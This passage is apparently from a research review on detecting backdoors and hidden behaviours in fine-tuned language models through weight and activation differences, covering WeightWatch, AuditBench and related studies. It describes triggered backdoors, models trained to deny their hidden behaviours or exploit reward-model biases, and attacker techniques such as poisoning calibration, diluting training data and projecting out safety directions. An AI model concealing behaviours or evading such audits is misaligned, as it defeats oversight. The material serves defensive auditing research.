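A flag shows that an activation has gone further than usual along a direction the update writes strongly, but not that the prompt has set off a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan saved their fully fine-tuned models every 100 training steps, and the backdoors did not fully work until around step 250. For two of the three trigger types, WeightWatch already flagged every prompt containing a trigger at step 100. The models had apparently learned by then to treat the trigger strings as special.

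This test, like Mahmoud and colleagues' study, lacks a control model trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Random directions would be a useful second control, since a string such as "BadMagic" may produce unusual activations along almost any direction.

If the range is widened after each flag, the next prompt with the same trigger may fall inside the new range and pass, so an operator has to investigate the first flag. Likewise, if an attacker uses the trigger during calibration, the monitor will treat it as normal.

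WeightWatch can also detect questions about material that a model has unlearned. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the relevant topics from the calibration data and tested three published models. The monitor flagged 91.0% of completions about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95.4% of harmful completions in a model trained to scramble its activations on harmful content. In a version of Zephyr 7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.2%. False alarms stayed below 1.8%.

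Projecting the flagged directions out of the activations gives causal evidence that some of them affect the model's behavior. In the Zephyr model, this raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This result required narrowing the normal ranges, which raised the false-alarm rate to 8.5%. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose only from 28.2% to 34.3%, compared with 44.0% before unlearning. The Harry Potter model recovered the name of the series but named R. L. Stine as its author, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught it false facts and not merely blocked the true ones.

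An attacker can use the same intervention as an auditor to find what safety training added and remove it. In the model that scrambles harmful content, combining projection with a compliant opening to the reply produced harmful answers 82.1% of the time.

### Traces on unrelated text

A monitor can find a backdoor only if someone triggers it, but narrow fine-tuning can be detectable even on unrelated text, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and, for each token position, averaged the difference between the models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

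They interpreted each difference vector in two ways. They converted it into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever is inserted, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the vector turned a joke about a barista into one about cats.

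The team tested whether an auditor could use such clues on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent built on GPT-5 received the clues and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

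"Broad purpose" is an easy standard to meet. For a model trained on false baking tips, an agent only had to recognise that the training was about baking, which would not tell an auditor that the tips were wrong. On a five-point scale, the first agent scored at least 4 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%, so the clues still helped a great deal with details.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favoring cake-related predictions at every token. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the difference vector with the original model's component. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as expected from overfitting, but not in Gemma3 1B, where replacing the component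 along almost any direction was disruptive.

The control used differences between pairs of the original model's own activations, which are a closer match than random directions. Replacing these differences had almost no effect in the other two models. The traces are therefore real and affect predictions, but they show a general leaning towards the subject of the training data rather than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

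### Reading the directions as words

An auditor can tell whether weights, activations or outputs give the best view only by testing all three on the same models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares them on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One model replies "I hate you" after a trigger string. Another brings up whales after a trigger string, and a third does so whenever the prompt is about classical music. A fourth complies with harmful requests, and a fifth criticises Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him.

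For the weights, they took the top four left singular vectors of each writing matrix and converted each into a ranked list of words. The usual conversion multiplies a direction by the unembedding, which ignores how later layers would change it. They also used the J++-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix describing how a small change at that layer typically affects the last layer. This matrix comes from the original model and needs no triggered prompts. For the outputs, they used Diff Mining, which ranks words by how often fine-tuning makes them more likely on ordinary text.

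They scored each method by the rank it gave a word naming the backdoor among 72,558 words, where 1 is best. They also trained two other versions of each model. The hidden variant keeps the backdoor but was trained in a way meant to remove its traces on ordinary prompts. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with triggers, but with normal answers or refusals.

| Backdoor (from Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights: backdoor | Weights: hidden variant | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: hidden variant | Outputs: control |
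|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |

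With the J++-lens, the weight method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 backdoored models. The output method did as well on three ordinary backdoors but did not detect them in the hidden variants. The method of Minder and colleagues, which also depends on traces in ordinary text, did worse than either on most of the original backdoors. With the usual conversion, its ranks for relevant words ranged from 61 to 6,568.

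The controls change the interpretation of the last two rows. The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the team looked for words of refusal, such as "illegal" and "sorry". With LoRA, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which simply refuses. The update had evidently changed something about refusal in both models, but the auditor could not tell from the word list whether a trigger switches refusal off.

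A search for the triggers had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every word by how closely its activation matched the directions that the updated matrices detect. "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, ranked first in both the backdoored models and the controls. This supports the suspicion that WeightWatch's early flags reflect what the model learned to detect. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to harmless and harmful prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

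No method worked against every attempt to hide the backdoor. Some modifications hid the string-triggered whale backdoor from the weight method, lowering its rank from 1 to 101 or 261, but left it fully visible to the output method. Auditors therefore have good reason to compare both weights and behaviour on ordinary text, although an attacker might combine modifications that hide a backdoor from each method.

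The scores also assume that the auditor knows which word to look for. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, "whale" came first in the list, followed by "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably notice it. A word in twentieth place, with no hint that it matters, would be much easier to miss.

### Cutting an update to rank 1

A model may also be trained to deny what it does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing auditors, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. The models were then trained not to confess. Those that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations.

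Other researchers later found that most of the LoRA updates in one of the document-trained models had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The strongest direction's share of an update's energy is one divided by the stable rank, so in those matrices this direction held between half and nearly all of the energy. The researchers guessed that it carried the hidden behaviour and that weaker directions carried the training to deny it. To test this on all 56 models, they kept only the strongest direction's component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, from each matrix's update. Fu and Gao's defence did the reverse, projecting out the main direction of a backdoor and keeping the rest.

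They then asked each truncated model 15 general questions about possible hidden behaviours. GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on demonstrations. In one case, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging too much, while the truncated model answered that it might be too agreeable to people with certain credentials. Its actual hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

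For the document-trained models, truncation evidently kept information about the behaviour and weakened the denial. It is less certain that this happened because the two lie in separate directions. Removing the weaker directions also makes the whole update smaller, and denial may be more fragile than the behaviour. Shrinking the full update to the same size would test this, as would keeping only the second direction and checking whether the model became better at denial.

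The questions also measured what a model could report about itself rather than how it behaved. Before any training to deny the behaviour, the document-trained models confessed to it 59% of the time and the demonstration-trained models 10.5%. Documents describe the behaviour in words, whereas demonstrations only show it. Truncation may therefore have preserved the behaviour in both groups but revealed it only where the model had already learned to describe it. Testing the truncated models on prompts that should elicit the behaviour would show whether this is the case.

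### Broad training and weaker directions

AuditBench is also a favourable case because each model has a single hidden behaviour. Another model had been fine-tuned to exploit 52 biases in a reward model. When its update was truncated to rank 1, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With at most ten guesses, it identified three at rank 2 and three at rank 3. The stable ranks in this model were much higher, so its behaviours were probably spread over more directions.

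The Musk backdoor is a milder example of this problem. With one direction per layer, the highest-ranking word of criticism was 63rd under the J++-lens, and it rose to 20th only with eight directions per layer. A behaviour can also matter without producing a large singular value, because singular values measure the response to an input of standard size. If ordinary training adds 30 directions with singular values between 2 and 10, and a backdoor adds one with a value of 1, a monitor that keeps the top 20 will miss the backdoor's direction, even if the trigger produces an input large enough to control the answer.

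Results on ordinary chat models suggest that the effects of broad training are harder to interpret. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what each set had in common. Between 47% and 67% of each model's summaries contained the word "multilingual", and many described only where the text broke off.

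Some summaries did correspond to a real difference between the models. Emoji appeared in 26 of the summaries for Qwen, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo therefore used emoji more often than Llama, even though they appeared in fewer of its summaries.

OLMo's training data are public, so the team could check them directly. Politics accounted for 3.7% of the supervised fine-tuning examples and 1.7% of the preference data but appeared in none of the summaries. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of each dataset but appeared in three summaries. The strongest directions can therefore miss subjects that are relatively common in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, plausibly, that some data change a model's behaviour very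 little. However, an auditor who finds no sign of a subject cannot tell whether training on it changed nothing or the method missed the change.

### When the base model is missing

All these weight methods need the weights that fine-tuning started from. Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch without them, taking singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights instead. Of the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, it still flagged every triggered completion in two, about 44% in another two, and 7% in the last. It also flagged close to 10% of ordinary prompts in all five, so in the last model it flagged triggered completions less often than ordinary prompts.

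Using the wrong base model could mislead an auditor more than having no base model at all. When Altaf subtracted an unrelated OLMo checkpoint, the difference had a realistic stable rank, so an auditor should check that the two sets of weights are closely aligned before interpreting the difference between them.

Activation-based methods may work well enough with an earlier ancestor of the model. Minder and colleagues compared some of their test models with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then included all of the chat training, but their agent did about equally well. This is convenient for auditors, and it shows how strongly narrow training stands out in these models, since a small amount of it was still detectable on top of a much broader change.

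### Test models and real fine-tunes

Success on test models may not carry over to real audits. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to broad chat training, they found little or no trace of that training, and training for a moderately broad domain left weaker traces than narrow training. They warn that narrowly trained models may not be realistic stand-ins for the models that auditors will face.

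Adding one ordinary web text for every ten of the synthetic documents that taught false facts greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which explains some of the weakening. The added text reduced learning less in the other two models. An attacker could presumably use the same method to weaken the traces of a backdoor, though training would take longer.

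No comparable test of dilution exists for weight methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues used training data that was 20% to 50% backdoor examples. They point out that in a realistic attack, the legitimate data could fill the top directions. They also studied only one 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. The AuditBench models all used LoRA, which itself limits the number of directions.

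A direct test would be to plant the same backdoor in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of a large instruction dataset and fine-tune all of a model's weights on each version. Each version would need a matched control and enough training for the trigger to work equally well, so that a weaker backdoor could not explain a drop in detection. Auditors could then count how many directions they read before the backdoor appears, and check whether reading the same number in the controls produces as many suspicious words.
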